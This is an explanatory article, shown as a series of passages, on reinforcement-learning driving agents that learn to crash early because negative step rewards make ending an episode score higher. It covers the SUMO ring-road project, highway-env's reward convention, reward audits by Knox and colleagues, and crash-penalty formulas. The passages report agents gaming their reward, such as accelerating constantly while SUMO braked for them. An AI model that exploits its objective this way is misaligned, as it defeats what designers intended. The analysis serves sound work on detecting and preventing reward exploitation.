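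Across 10 runs in each setup, robots with the second chance reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps on average. But when Wang and colleagues allowed 50 collisions, the success rate stayed below that of the standard setup. They attribute this to many near-identical failures in the data. The progress reward gave the robots little reason to crash on purpose, so the experiment measures how much short episodes hinder learning rather than the strength of an early-crash policy.

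The agent finds better actions by trying them, but each update that favours crashing also makes it try other actions less often. If the policy selects a crashing manoeuvre with a probability of 5% at each step, about one drive in 22 lasts all 60 steps. At 10%, this falls to about one in 560, and at 20% to about one in 650,000. Successful drives, which would earn nine points more than expected, soon become too rare to affect training.

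Good driving is hard to find even without this obstacle. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes how policy-gradient methods have difficulty finding high rewards early in training without guidance through the large range of possible actions.

Freire and colleagues describe a similar trap in agents that learn from people's preferences. If the agent wrongly predicts a low reward for a good state, it learns to avoid that state and never collects the data that would correct the prediction. Making 10% of the agent's actions random gave the most stable results of the three changes they tried. This may help less on a long road, because a few random actions are unlikely to produce a complete drive.

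### What helps a learner get past the trap

The agent in the example needs either an easier drive or a better starting policy, which demonstrations can provide. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) compared racing agents that learned from scratch with agents that learned corrections to an existing driving policy. The agents that started with a policy could drive from the outset and had fewer than 1,500 collisions in all of training, while those that learned from scratch had substantially more. Pretraining on demonstrations also reduced early collisions.

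However, the agents that learned from scratch did not settle on crashing, and after full training they performed almost as well as those that kept the existing policy throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a good starting policy prevents many early failures, but not that it keeps an agent from settling on crashing.

Starting closer to the goal makes the drive easier. If the car in the example has a 10% chance of crashing at each step, driving scores lower than crashing at once when the car starts 60 steps from the goal, but higher when it starts 27 or fewer steps away. A designer could start the car within 27 steps of the goal and move the starting point farther back as the car improves, so that the part of the road it hasn't learned is always short.

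Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Nav*, tested a related change to where a simulated four-legged robot restarts. After many collisions, they returned the robot to its position about two seconds earlier instead of to the start of the course. On the hardest maps, this raised the success rate from 83% to 90% and lowered the collision rate from 8% to 5%. They added a penalty for termination so that the robot could not exploit repeated collisions.

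Easier traffic can have the same effect as a shorter road. *D'BEAST* (2026) trains a driving agent in CARLA in six stages, from a straight road to a loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, and adds demonstrations from a rule-based teacher. The agent advances only after it reaches the goal from at least 16 of 20 starting positions. That success rate of at least 80% is well above the 25% in the example, although it may fall when the next stage begins.

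*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured benefit. The researchers trained agents on thousands of traffic scenarios and selected the most useful ones for learning at each point, based partly on the agent's success rate. These agents reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than agents trained on randomly selected scenarios, which cut training time by 77%. Both groups learned to drive, so this too is evidence of faster learning, not of escape from an early-crash policy.

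Reducing penalties at the start of training is riskier. *MILER* (2026) lowers the penalties for collisions and rough driving during the first 2% of training, so that the agent explores and doesn't settle on standing still. For the car in the example, lowering the crash penalty from 5 to 1 would raise the success rate it needs from 25% to 37.5%, so a change meant to prevent standing still could lead some agents to crash instead.

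### A robot arm that collided in every episode

This kind of collapse may have occurred in a study of a simulated robot arm. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained the arm to reach a goal behind two pillars it could not observe. In preliminary runs, touching a pillar ended the episode. Without an extra safety term in the reward, the policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training.

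The main runs used these reward terms:

- minus the distance to the goal in metres, at every step;
- a step cost of 0.05;
- 5 points for reaching the goal;
- 1 point per metre of progress towards it;
- a small penalty for abrupt changes in the size of a movement;
- a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar;
- the safety term, which penalises coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar, and a penalty for rising above the pillars.

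If the preliminary runs used similar values, the reward fits the pattern of the driving example. An arm that stays 0.3 metres from the goal loses 0.35 points per step, which is more than the collision penalty, and 35 points over a full 100-step episode. An arm that reaches the goal efficiently, in about ten steps, scores roughly +3. Reaching the goal would score highest, but colliding early would score far higher than wandering around for the whole episode.

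Hao didn't isolate the cause, and a simpler explanation is that the arm heads directly for the goal. The straight line from the start to every possible goal passes through at least one pillar, so the arm would collide every time without gaining anything from the collision. Collisions that came sooner and sooner as training went on would point to an early-crash policy, but the collision rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

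Ending the episode at a collision seemed to matter. In the main runs, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step. Without the safety term or the height penalty, 21 of 30 policies learned to avoid collisions completely in the test episodes, and the average collision rate at the end of training was 4%.

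## Recorded cases in driving simulators

### The ring-road task

The most detailed account of an early-crash policy in a driving simulator is SUMO RL Mixed Traffic, one developer's online documentation of a project to train a car in simulated traffic. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is a traffic simulator that moves vehicles according to models of human driving and lets other software control some of them. The developer put a few cars on a single-lane ring road. The lead car changed speed at random, and the agent controlled the car behind it.

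Under SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's *Problem Formulation*, the agent should keep a safe distance, match the speed of the traffic and avoid abrupt changes in acceleration. Every 0.1 seconds, it receives the speed and position of every car and chooses an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². A full drive lasts 500 seconds, or 5,000 steps. The road is a ring with no destination, so no reward for arriving offsets the negative step rewards.

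The reward combines three squared errors. With the default weights in *Reward Redesign* and a desired gap of 20 metres, it is

R = −[Σ(vᵢ − 15)² + 0.5(g − 20)² + 0.1a²]/100

Here vᵢ is the speed in m/s of each car except the lead car, g is the gap in front of the agent's car, and a is the previous acceleration of the agent's car. Gap errors above 20 metres count as 20. Suppose three cars follow the lead car, each 3 m/s away from the target speed of 15 m/s, and the agent's gap is 7 metres too long. The error terms add up to 27 + 24.5 = 51.5, which gives a reward of about −0.5, the developer's figure for a typical step.

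Good driving can't always reduce this loss. If the lead car slows to 7 m/s and the other three match its speed, as they should, their speed errors alone reduce the reward by 1.92 points per step. That is almost twice the one-off penalty for a collision, and the agent drives only one of the three cars.

### How SUMO's built-in safety hid the problem

The developer first noticed a different fault, which was that the agent had learned to accelerate all the time. It could do this because SUMO, under this project's default safety settings, replaces any speed command that would make a car hit the one in front.

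To find out how often this happened, the developer recorded each commanded speed and the car's actual speed one step later. SUMO had changed 4,829 of 4,872 commands, or 99.1%. The largest change was 13 m/s, but the average was 0.17 m/s. Most commands were for an acceleration of about 1.5 m/s², which adds 0.15 m/s in a 0.1-second step. The average correction therefore roughly cancelled the speed increase the agent had commanded, and SUMO's car-following model controlled the car.

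The reward encouraged constant acceleration. SUMO braked for the agent when it accelerated unsafely, so traffic kept flowing, but did not override unnecessary braking, which widened the gap and lowered the reward. The developer reports that three algorithms all learned some version of constant acceleration: Q-learning, Q-learning with a neural network, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method.

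The step rewards were already negative at this stage, but SUMO blocked most ways of ending the drive. SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's *Lagrangian PPO Reward Tuning*, a log of the experiments, records a crash around step 4,300 with the safety checks on. The car had driven for more than seven minutes by then, so this doesn't look like an early-crash policy.

### What happened when the developer switched it off

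To make the agent do its own braking, the developer turned off SUMO's safety checks and added three replacements:

- a penalty for gaps below 5 metres, which grows to 10 points at contact;
- an emergency brake for gaps below 2.5 metres;
- a penalty of 1 point for a collision, which ends the episode.

The agent now collided. In a second attempt, the developer added a filter that lowered the commanded acceleration if the next step would leave too small a gap. The developer also added a penalty whose weight could rise during training if the gaps stayed too small, but the agent still collided.

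*Reward Redesign* attributes both failures to the negative rewards. The developer calculates that a crash at step 100 avoids about 2,400 of the 2,500 points that a full drive loses, and concludes that the agent learned to collide early to escape the remaining step penalties. The developer first tried to treat collisions as truncations, then replaced the reward with one that is never negative.

### Does the explanation hold up?

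The saving of 2,400 points is an undiscounted sum, but the algorithms maximize discounted rewards. SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's *Algorithms* lists default discount factors of 0.99 for PPO and the neural-network version of Q-learning, and 0.98 for ordinary Q-learning. At γ = 0.99, crashing gains only about 49 points, but it still scores far higher than driving on.

The conclusion also doesn't depend much on the estimate of −0.5 per step. SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's *PPO Refactoring*, which compares several versions of the training code, reports that the score per drive settled at about −1,500 in one version and −5,000 in another. If those drives lasted the full 5,000 steps, the average losses were 0.3 and 1 point per step:

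| Average loss per step | Loss over 5,000 steps, undiscounted | Future loss at γ = 0.98 | Future loss at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,500 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 25 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |

Even the smallest discounted loss is 15 times the collision penalty.

The penalty for small gaps makes crashing less attractive, because the car has to pass through those gaps before it can hit anything. If the penalty applies at full size, a car that closes in at 10 m/s loses 12 points over four steps, at gaps of 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres. A car that closes in at 2 m/s takes much longer and loses about 78 points. At γ = 0.99, a fast collision would then still score higher than driving on, but a slow one wouldn't. If the developer divided this penalty by 100, like the other parts of the reward, it would be too small to matter at either speed.

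The project's pages disagree about when the 1-point collision penalty was added. *Reward Redesign* includes it in the first attempt, but *Lagrangian PPO*, SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's description of the later design, describes it as a late addition and says that collisions previously had no explicit penalty. This makes little difference to the incentive to crash, since both 0 and 1 are far below the break-even penalty.

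So the reward did give the agent an incentive to crash. It is harder to establish that this incentive caused the recorded collisions, because the emergency brake could have failed without it. The developer says that the brake checked only one step ahead, which was too short for a car closing in quickly. With a deceleration of 3 m/s² and 2.5 metres left, a car can avoid a collision only if it is closing in at less than about 4 m/s. In one example from the log, the lead car slows from 15 to 7 m/s. A follower that fails to react would approach it at 8 m/s and need almost 11 metres to match its speed.

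The filter in the second attempt also checked only one step ahead. With a minimum gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 8 m/s, it would first intervene at about 5.8 metres, which is too late unless the simulator lets the car brake harder than 3 m/s². The developer argues that the filter wasn't at fault, since it later worked with the new reward. But by then the agent had learned to follow the lead car and may rarely have needed to brake that hard.

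*Lagrangian PPO* adds another possible cause. For a time, the reward's target speed was the lead car's current speed, so it jumped whenever the lead car changed speed. The developer blames the collisions on the negative rewards combined with these jumps. When the lead car slowed from 15 to 7 m/s, three followers still travelling at 15 m/s would suddenly incur a combined penalty of 1.92 points per step, even if they had been driving perfectly a moment earlier. Such jumps would make the reward harder to learn from and strengthen the incentive to crash.

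The log contains some evidence that the sign of the reward mattered. In one set of training runs, SUMO's safety checks were off and the reward was the new, non-negative one, but the target speed still jumped. The agent drove badly, barely accelerating, lagging behind the lead car and letting the gap vary between 0 and 200 metres. But its scores ranged from 500 to 4,000. Since the new reward is at most 1 per step, those drives must have lasted at least 500 steps, so the agent was no longer crashing at the first opportunity. After the developer averaged the target speed over 20 seconds and fixed the desired gap, the car followed the lead car for a full drive without crashing.

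The reward values gave the agent an incentive to crash early, and this sequence fits the developer's explanation that the incentive caused the crashes. But it isn't a controlled test. The developer changed several parts of the system between the failed and successful attempts and didn't publish crash times for the failed ones. If the agent was crashing to escape the step penalties, its drives should have become shorter as training progressed, and it should have accelerated towards the car in front even when it had room to brake. If the brake caused the crashes, they should have clustered around moments when the car in front suddenly slowed.

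### The warning in highway-env

The Farama Foundation's documentation for highway-env, a set of driving tasks, forbids negative rewards because an agent that can't find a good trajectory might "prefer terminating an episode early (by causing a collision)" to driving on and risking a negative return. By convention, rewards in most of the tasks therefore lie between 0 and 1.

This warning comes from people who build driving environments. The Foundation reports no agent that learned to crash and no comparison between positive and negative rewards. The warning may be based on experience or, equally, on the kind of calculation that Martin and colleagues turned into a theorem.

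The documentation is not entirely consistent, because it justifies the range from 0 to 1 partly by saying that adding a constant to the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. That is false when a crash can shorten the episode, and if it were true for these tasks, negative rewards would be harmless.

The parking task breaks the rule because its reward is negative unless the car is parked perfectly. A crash could score higher than continuing to drive, depending on the collision penalty and how far from the space the car would otherwise remain. The task is therefore a natural place to look for an early-crash policy, but the Foundation doesn't describe one.

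### Other driving rewards and a disputed case

Tutorials and documentation include other reward functions that penalize each step and let the episode end early. The problem could occur with these rewards, but the failures reported in these sources are different.

In *Longer-term model results*, a tutorial on training a car in CARLA, the agent gains 1 point for every frame above 50 km/h and loses 1 for every frame below it. A collision subtracts 200 points and ends the episode. Without discounting, a car that never got above 50 km/h would lose more than the collision penalty after 200 frames. But at γ = 0.99, its future loss would be at most 100, so crashing would score lower than driving slowly. The tutorial doesn't report early crashes. The first problem it describes is that the value estimates grew out of control, which it attributes at least partly to the size of the collision penalty.

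The racing task described on the documentation page *Car Racing* subtracts 0.1 points per frame and divides 1,000 points among the tiles of the track. On a track with 300 tiles, each tile is worth 3.3 points, which offsets the penalty for 33 frames, so a car that keeps moving along the track gains reward overall. An inexperienced agent stuck on the grass only loses reward, up to a discounted total of 10 points at γ = 0.99, and would score higher by ending the episode if it could do so for a smaller penalty.

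AWS avoids the problem in an example reward function for DeepRacer, its small self-driving race car. The car receives 1 point per step while all its wheels are on the track and it stays at least a short distance from the edge. Otherwise it receives 0.001. Because every step earns a positive reward, the car never gains by ending the drive early.

A beginner's project in the Unity game engine is a closer example of a car leaving the road on purpose, and it shows how unreliable a diagnosis can be. The car earned 1 point for driving along a straight road to a checkpoint. Falling off the road subtracted 0.25 points and ended the episode. At every step, the car also received 0.001 times its speed towards the checkpoint, so moving away from it reduced the reward. After more than an hour of training, the car still sometimes turned to the side and fell off.

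In a forum discussion, another user suggested that the car might be falling off to escape negative rewards after missing the checkpoint. This is possible because a car moving away at 5 units per second loses 0.005 points per step, which adds up to 0.5 at γ = 0.99 if it never turns around, twice the penalty for falling. But after the developer removed the per-step term from the reward and trained for about seven hours, the car still sometimes steered off its target. Steering improved after the developer replaced the checkpoint with a visible cube and simplified the agent's inputs.

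The test was informal, and the developer changed several things in the last step, so it doesn't identify the true cause. But it is evidence against the escape explanation, because the behaviour continued without the negative reward that was supposed to cause it. Many similar diagnoses get less testing than this. Someone sees a car crash, notices a negative reward and infers that the agent crashed to escape it.

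### Why published cases are rare

Clear examples are also scarce in the research literature. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, meaning bad behaviour that a reward function encourages and an agent learns. They point to one mild case, in which racing cars trained by Jaritz and colleagues stayed in the centre of the track because the reward favoured it, although this wasn't the fastest line.

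Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may have removed the worst loopholes before publication. They asked authors how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that described the process had used trial and error. The teams chose reward terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove satisfactorily. Researchers working this way would easily notice a car that crashed on purpose every time, fix the reward, and describe only the working version in the paper.

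The ring-road project shows how this could happen. Its final version follows the lead car for a whole drive without crashing. If the developer had published only that version, readers would have no reason to suspect that an earlier one crashed. We know about the failure because the documentation includes the abandoned attempts, which research papers usually have little space for.

Still, the replies show only that the teams adjusted their rewards, not that they did so to fix early crashes. Early-crash policies may also be uncommon in this literature because many driving agents are rewarded for speed or progress, which a crash would cut short.

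Some cases could also go unnoticed in published results. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the lane centre. Only three reported the agents' returns, and most compared agents by other measures, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that favoured them.

Readers often can't calculate a reliable break-even crash penalty from a paper, because they need the reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one thoroughly described all four. For the other nine, they had to ask the authors.

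Tuning the reward also doesn't guarantee that the incentive to crash is gone. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the setting where it was tested. They also suspect that researchers often train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning. A reward tuned on short routes could therefore still favour crashing on longer ones.

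## Checking a reward function and a trained policy for the problem

### The preference test

A designer can check for an incentive to crash before training an agent, because calculating the return of an imagined drive only requires adding up its rewards. Knox and colleagues propose describing two drives that people would clearly rank in the same order, calculating both returns, and checking that the better drive scores higher. If it doesn't, the reward function is flawed. The test doesn't measure how serious the flaw is, although the flaw probably matters if people strongly prefer one of the drives.

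Knox and colleagues' comparison of a parked car with one that crashes halfway, described earlier, is an application of this test. They ignored discounting, gave the moving car the best reward it could plausibly earn before the collision, and assumed a 1-kilometre route where they couldn't estimate the length. These are their results, rounded, with the return of a drive that arrives:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
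|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through crowds (LeTS-Drive) | −516 | −120 | −31 |
| Intersection with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Urban roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Towns in CARLA, reward per metre | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Towns in CARLA, reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Towns in CARLA, agent sets a target speed | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
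| Towns in CARLA, reward for speed and position | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

Only the first two rewards rank the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues expect a similar share of failures among the nine papers for which they didn't do the calculation.

The −516 for LeTS-Drive looks like a mistake. At the assumed speed, the reward formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that reproduces the paper's later results for this reward. The ranking is the same with either value.

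The seven failures come mostly from rewards for progress or speed. In the CARLA task with a reward per metre, a crash subtracts about 2 points, nearly all of them for leaving the lane, so driving two metres makes up for the penalty. But in all nine rows, arriving scores higher than crashing halfway, so the result doesn't show that seven of the nine published rewards produce policies that crash early.

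### Four drives instead of two

A crash halfway through a good drive is a poor model of an early-crash policy, which ends the episode as soon as it can. To test for that, a designer can calculate the returns of four drives, which most people would rank from worst to best in this order:

- an immediate crash, or whichever quick ending has the smallest penalty;
- standing still until the time limit;
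- a slow, safe drive, for example at half the intended speed;
- a successful drive at the intended speed.

The result depends on how many of the other three drives score lower than the immediate crash:

| The immediate crash scores higher than | Consequence |
|---|---|
| none of them | no incentive to crash in these cases |
| standing still | a car that is stuck for good gains by crashing |
| standing still and the slow drive | a cautious beginner can gain by crashing, although a good driver would not |
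| all three | crashing early is the best of the four policies |

Without discounting, an immediate crash scores higher than standing still under only two of the nine surveyed rewards. In the roundabout task, the crash loses about 10 points and standing still loses 50. In the CARLA task where the agent sets a target speed, the crash loses 50 and standing still loses 3,711. Under the other seven rewards, standing still scores at least as high as the crash.

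The figure of −3,711 also depends on Knox and colleagues' assumption that the target speed stays at 60 km/h, which makes the parked car lose reward for being too slow. But the agent can lower the target itself. Under the formula as transcribed, a parked car that set its target speed close to zero would collect a reward for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and could end up with roughly 2,000 points, more than the 550 for arriving. A designer should therefore look for the highest-scoring way to stand still, not just the most obvious one.

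If the time limit is a termination, the designer should count the loss from standing still only up to the limit, plus any timeout penalty. If it is a truncation, the designer should use the loss from standing still forever, c/(1 − γ).

### Why the test needs two discount factors

Knox and colleagues leave out discounting because they regard it as an aid to learning and not as part of the task. Calculating returns without it is a sensible way to check whether the reward ranks drives as the designer intended. But the algorithm maximizes the discounted return, so the designer also has to repeat the calculation with the training discount factor.

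The two results can disagree. On the 200-step trip discussed earlier, a crash penalty of 3 passes the test without discounting but fails it at γ = 0.99. If only the undiscounted test fails, the reward may work at the current γ but create an incentive to crash when someone later raises it.

A discount factor (γ) of 0.99 is common, but one of the surveyed papers uses 0.9 and LeTS-Drive uses 1. *MILER* also uses 1, to prevent hasty driving, and reports that this makes training harder. For an agent trained with γ = 1, the two calculations are the same, and step penalties late in a long drive count in full.

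### Auditing a roundabout reward

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, trained cars to cross a busy roundabout in CARLA. The design is old, but Knox and colleagues obtained nearly all the information needed to audit it. Its reward, the urban one from earlier sections, has a penalty of 10 for a collision, 1 for leaving the lane and 0.1 for every 0.1-second step. Chen and colleagues write that they included the step penalty to penalize the car for standing still.

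The agent makes a decision every four steps, so a stationary car loses 0.4 per decision. The 50-second limit allows 125 decisions, and Knox and colleagues list running out of time as a termination. At γ = 0.99, standing still until the limit therefore loses

0.4 × (1 − 0.99¹²⁵)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 28.6

This is nearly three times the collision penalty. A car that would otherwise stand still until the limit does better by crashing if it has at least 29 decisions left, or about 12 seconds. If it can leave the lane instead, for a penalty of 1, it does better by leaving with as few as three decisions left.

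The result depends on applying the discount once per decision. Someone who overlooked the repeated actions and discounted every 0.1-second step would get a loss of 9.9 for standing still, just below the collision penalty, and wrongly conclude that it scores higher than crashing.

The comparison changes as soon as the car moves. The reward adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step, up to 5, so each metre of driving earns about 10 points. At 1 metre per second, the car gains 3.6 points per decision after the step penalty and earns more than the collision penalty in 1.2 seconds. With the 125-metre route that Knox and colleagues assume, the four drives score as follows:

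| Drive | Return without discounting | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate crash | −10 | −10 |
| Standing still for 50 seconds | −50 | −28.6 |
| Slow drive at 2.5 m/s | 1,200 | 687 |
| Successful drive at 5 m/s | 1,225 | 914 |

Only a car that cannot get moving again has a reason to crash. Even a policy early in training should be able to learn not to crash early, since it has to move to hit something and will collect the speed reward as it moves.

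The experiments fit this calculation. With 100 other vehicles on the map, the best agent reached the goal in 58% of its 50 test drives. One agent, a baseline that learned directly from camera images, kept turning right and leaving the lane, even on an empty road. There is no reason in the numbers to think that it gained by leaving the road, although its behaviour resembles an early-crash policy, particularly as the penalty for leaving the lane is only 1 point. If it had the same reward as the other agents, it was giving up about 10 points for every further metre it could have driven. Chen and colleagues describe it as stuck in a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes don't improve.

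### Auditing the SceneFactory reward

The simulator *SceneFactory* has a more complicated reward. The earlier calculation for an idle car included the simulator's penalty of 0.05 per step but left out its reward of up to 0.08 per step for the car's position in the lane.

A stationary car in the middle of its lane, pointing the right way, therefore gains 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 per step. Over the full 1,500 steps this adds up to 45 points without discounting, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. If the car stands across the lane instead, its position reward shrinks to 0.016 and it loses 0.034 per step. A correctly aligned car loses reward once it is more than about 1.2 metres from the centre of the lane.

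The table compares these cases with two drives along a straight 50-metre route. Driving earns 2 points per metre of progress, and the calculation assumes perfect lane-keeping and no other vehicles or road edges nearby:

| Drive | Return without discounting | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate collision | −6 | −6 |
| Standing still, centred in the lane | 45 | 3 |
| Standing still across the lane | −51 | −3.4 |
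| Standing still off the road | about −825 | about −55 |
| Slow drive at 2 m/s | 205 | 21 |
| Successful drive at 5 m/s | 169 | 42 |

Without discounting, a car stuck across its lane scores 45 points more by crashing than by waiting, but at the training value of γ = 0.99, waiting scores higher. Raising γ to 0.999 would make the idle car's loss about 26 points and create an incentive to crash, even with the reward function unchanged. The ranking of the two successful drives also reverses between the undiscounted and discounted scores, because a slow car collects the lane-keeping reward for longer.

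The incentive to crash is strong off the road under both discount factors. At 30 decisions per second, a car that gets no reward for progress loses more than the collision penalty in less than half a second. Touching the road edge also ends the episode, with a penalty of 20, which is better than spending more than 1.7 seconds off the road. Moving forward reduces the loss, and at 7.5 metres per second the progress reward cancels the off-road penalty. The problem is most likely when a car has slid off the road and stopped, and its policy hasn't learned how to get back.

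*SceneFactory* reports no early crashes. In tests on 64 unfamiliar road layouts, 80.1% of cars reached their goals and 4.6% collided with another vehicle, so the incentive to crash early clearly didn't dominate the final policy. But these figures can't rule out escapes by cars that have left the road, because the collision rate counts only contact between vehicles, and neither a collision nor a road-edge violation ended the drive during the tests.

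### Signs in the training log

Auditing the reward function shows whether an agent can earn a higher return by crashing early than by driving on. To find out whether a trained agent has learned to do this, the designer has to look at how it crashes. No study has tested which signs are reliable, so the ones below are inferred from how negative step rewards encourage crashing.

The clearest sign of the problem would be a return that rises as episodes get shorter. If the ring-road car goes from driving all 5,000 steps to crashing after 50, its undiscounted return rises from −2,500 to about −26. Episodes can also get shorter because the car reaches its goal faster, so the log should record collisions, road departures, arrivals and timeouts separately.

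The log has to record the discounted return that the algorithm maximizes. Many training programs plot the undiscounted sum instead, which can move in the opposite direction. On the earlier 200-step trip, with a crash penalty of 3, an agent that switches from finishing the trip to crashing at once lowers its undiscounted return from +10 to −3, which looks like a failure to learn. But its discounted return rises from −4.6 to −3. Returns are also hard to compare when the reward changes during training. With a design like *MILER*, which starts with reduced penalties, a designer would have to recalculate the returns with fixed penalties to compare early and late drives.

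Chen and colleagues drew horizontal lines across their learning curves to mark the approximate return for reaching the roundabout's entrance, each exit and the goal. A designer could do the same and add lines for an immediate crash and for standing still. If the return levels off at the crash line, the policy is worth inspecting, whatever its average crash rate.

The timing of crashes also helps, because deliberate crashes should move towards the first step at which a crash counts. In *SceneFactory*, the simulator ignores collisions during the first 24 steps after a car appears, so a cluster of crashes just after step 24 would suggest deliberate crashing. Crashes concentrated at one difficult bend would point to poor driving instead.

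The steering, braking and acceleration in the last second or two before impact can also help distinguish poor control from a learned crash. A car that has learned to avoid collisions should brake or steer away, even if it reacts too late, while one that has learned to crash should accelerate or steer towards something it could have missed. The designer can check this by moving the obstacle to the other side of the road. If the car changes direction to hit it, poor control is an unlikely explanation.

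### Comparing a crash with an edited drive

Knox and colleagues suggest a more rigorous check for any undesirable behaviour, which is to edit a recorded drive as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then compare the returns of the original and edited drives. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

The failures in the roundabout task are a good case for this check because almost all of them were collisions with the vehicle in front, which an early-crash policy might also produce. Suppose a car is 60 metres from its goal when the vehicle ahead stops for 10 seconds. Hitting it scores −10. In the edited drive, the car brakes, waits, and then drives to the goal at 5 metres per second, which scores about 388 at γ = 0.99, so the collision is a serious mistake under this reward. Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: the agent's input showed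 the speed of other vehicles only through fading traces of their past positions, and the network that compressed the image often lost them.

The edited drive needs a driver after the point where the original crashed. Using the agent's own policy shows whether crashing was better than the agent's current driving, while using a competent controller shows whether it was better than good driving. For an agent caught in the learning trap, crashing would be better than its own driving but worse than good driving. If the simulator can save its state, a designer can restart the car a few seconds before many different crashes and run both versions.

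### Retraining with one change

None of these signs proves that the incentive caused the crashes. The most direct test is to train new agents with only the incentive removed, and to repeat the training with and without it from several random starting points. If crashes become rarer or happen later in the drive, the incentive was probably responsible. If they continue as before, the next things to check are the controls, the sensors and the algorithm.

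One option is to reduce the step cost enough to move the break-even penalty below the crash penalty. With a crash penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, the ring-road car's average step cost would have to fall from 0.5 to less than 0.01. Halving it would leave the agent with almost the same reason to crash, so the test would be uninformative. A series of runs on both sides of the threshold would be more convincing than a single comparison, because early crashes should disappear near the predicted value. In the ring-road task, however, the car also learns to keep its speed and distance only from the step cost, so the designer should compare when crashes happen rather than how well the car drives.

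The other option is to change what happens after a collision and leave the reward alone. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a setup in which cars continue after a collision and can receive the collision penalty again. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the car stops where it is but still receives observations. For this test, the step penalty must also continue after the crash, or the car can still escape it by crashing. Longer episodes also change the agent's training data, so if the results improve, it is worth checking that reducing the step penalty has the same effect.

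In some training programs, changing one setting also changes another. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), each car has its own randomly chosen collision penalty coefficient, and a collision ends the car's drive only if that coefficient is at least 0.5. Raising the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore both increase the penalty and let the car end its drive by crashing. If cars then crashed more often, a designer who knew only about the larger penalty would be unable to explain why.

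## Raising the penalty for a crash

### Calculating a sufficient penalty

The obvious remedy is to make the crash penalty larger than the most the car could lose by driving on. If no ordinary step loses more than c_max, a drive that never ends loses at most c_max/(1 − γ), and one that ends after T steps loses at most the smaller amount c_max(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). If the penalty is above c_max/(1 − γ), crashing at once scores lower than driving on, however badly the car drives.

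*D'BEAST* provides most of the numbers for an example. Its agent makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, with γ = 0.98. It earns 1 point per metre of progress, loses 0.1 per decision and loses another 0.4 for standing still unnecessarily. Ignoring the separate penalties for hazardous events, the agent loses at most 0.5 per decision, so a crash penalty above 0.5/(1 − 0.98) = 25 is sufficient. For a car that has to wait for a pedestrian and loses only 0.1 per decision, a penalty above 5 would be enough. Raising γ to 0.99 would double both thresholds.

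### Collisions that become unavoidable before they happen

This calculation assumes that the car crashes immediately. But a crash may become unavoidable several seconds before impact, for example when a car approaches a stopped lorry too fast. The car keeps collecting rewards during those seconds, and discounting shrinks the penalty.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a penalty that covers this delay. They assume that every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that once a collision is unavoidable, it happens within H steps. Their argument compares two extremes:

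1. An unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps and then the crash penalty P, for a return of r_max(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − γᴴP.
2. A safe action earns at least r_min at every step forever, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The safe action therefore always scores higher if

P > [(r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max]/(1 − γ)

Thomas and colleagues state the result for a penalty C that the agent receives at every step forever after the violation. A one-off penalty has to be C/(1 − γ) to have the same effect. At γ = 0.99, a designer who used C as a one-off penalty would set it 100 times too low.

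The table gives one-off penalties at γ = 0.99 for a worst step reward of −0.5:

| Steps until the unavoidable collision, H | Best step reward 0 | Best step reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 66 |
| 30 | 68 | 103 |
| 50 | 83 | 148 |

The top row shows the break-even penalty for a drive with no destination. Positive rewards raise the required penalty because a reckless car can collect them before it crashes.

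The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. An appendix outlines an extension to random outcomes, in which an action counts as safe if its probability of leading to a violation is below p, and any other action must lead to one within H steps with probability at least q. The penalty formula is valid only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but according to the appendix, q cannot exceed p, so the extension doesn't work as written. Extending the proof is difficult because two actions with almost the same chance of a collision have almost the same expected penalty, and no finite penalty separates every such pair.

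Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that any large enough finite penalty makes the highest-scoring controller avoid failure wherever it can, provided that failure follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable. That controller also performs the original task best among all safe controllers, and raising the penalty further doesn't change this. They too assume that each action's outcome is certain.

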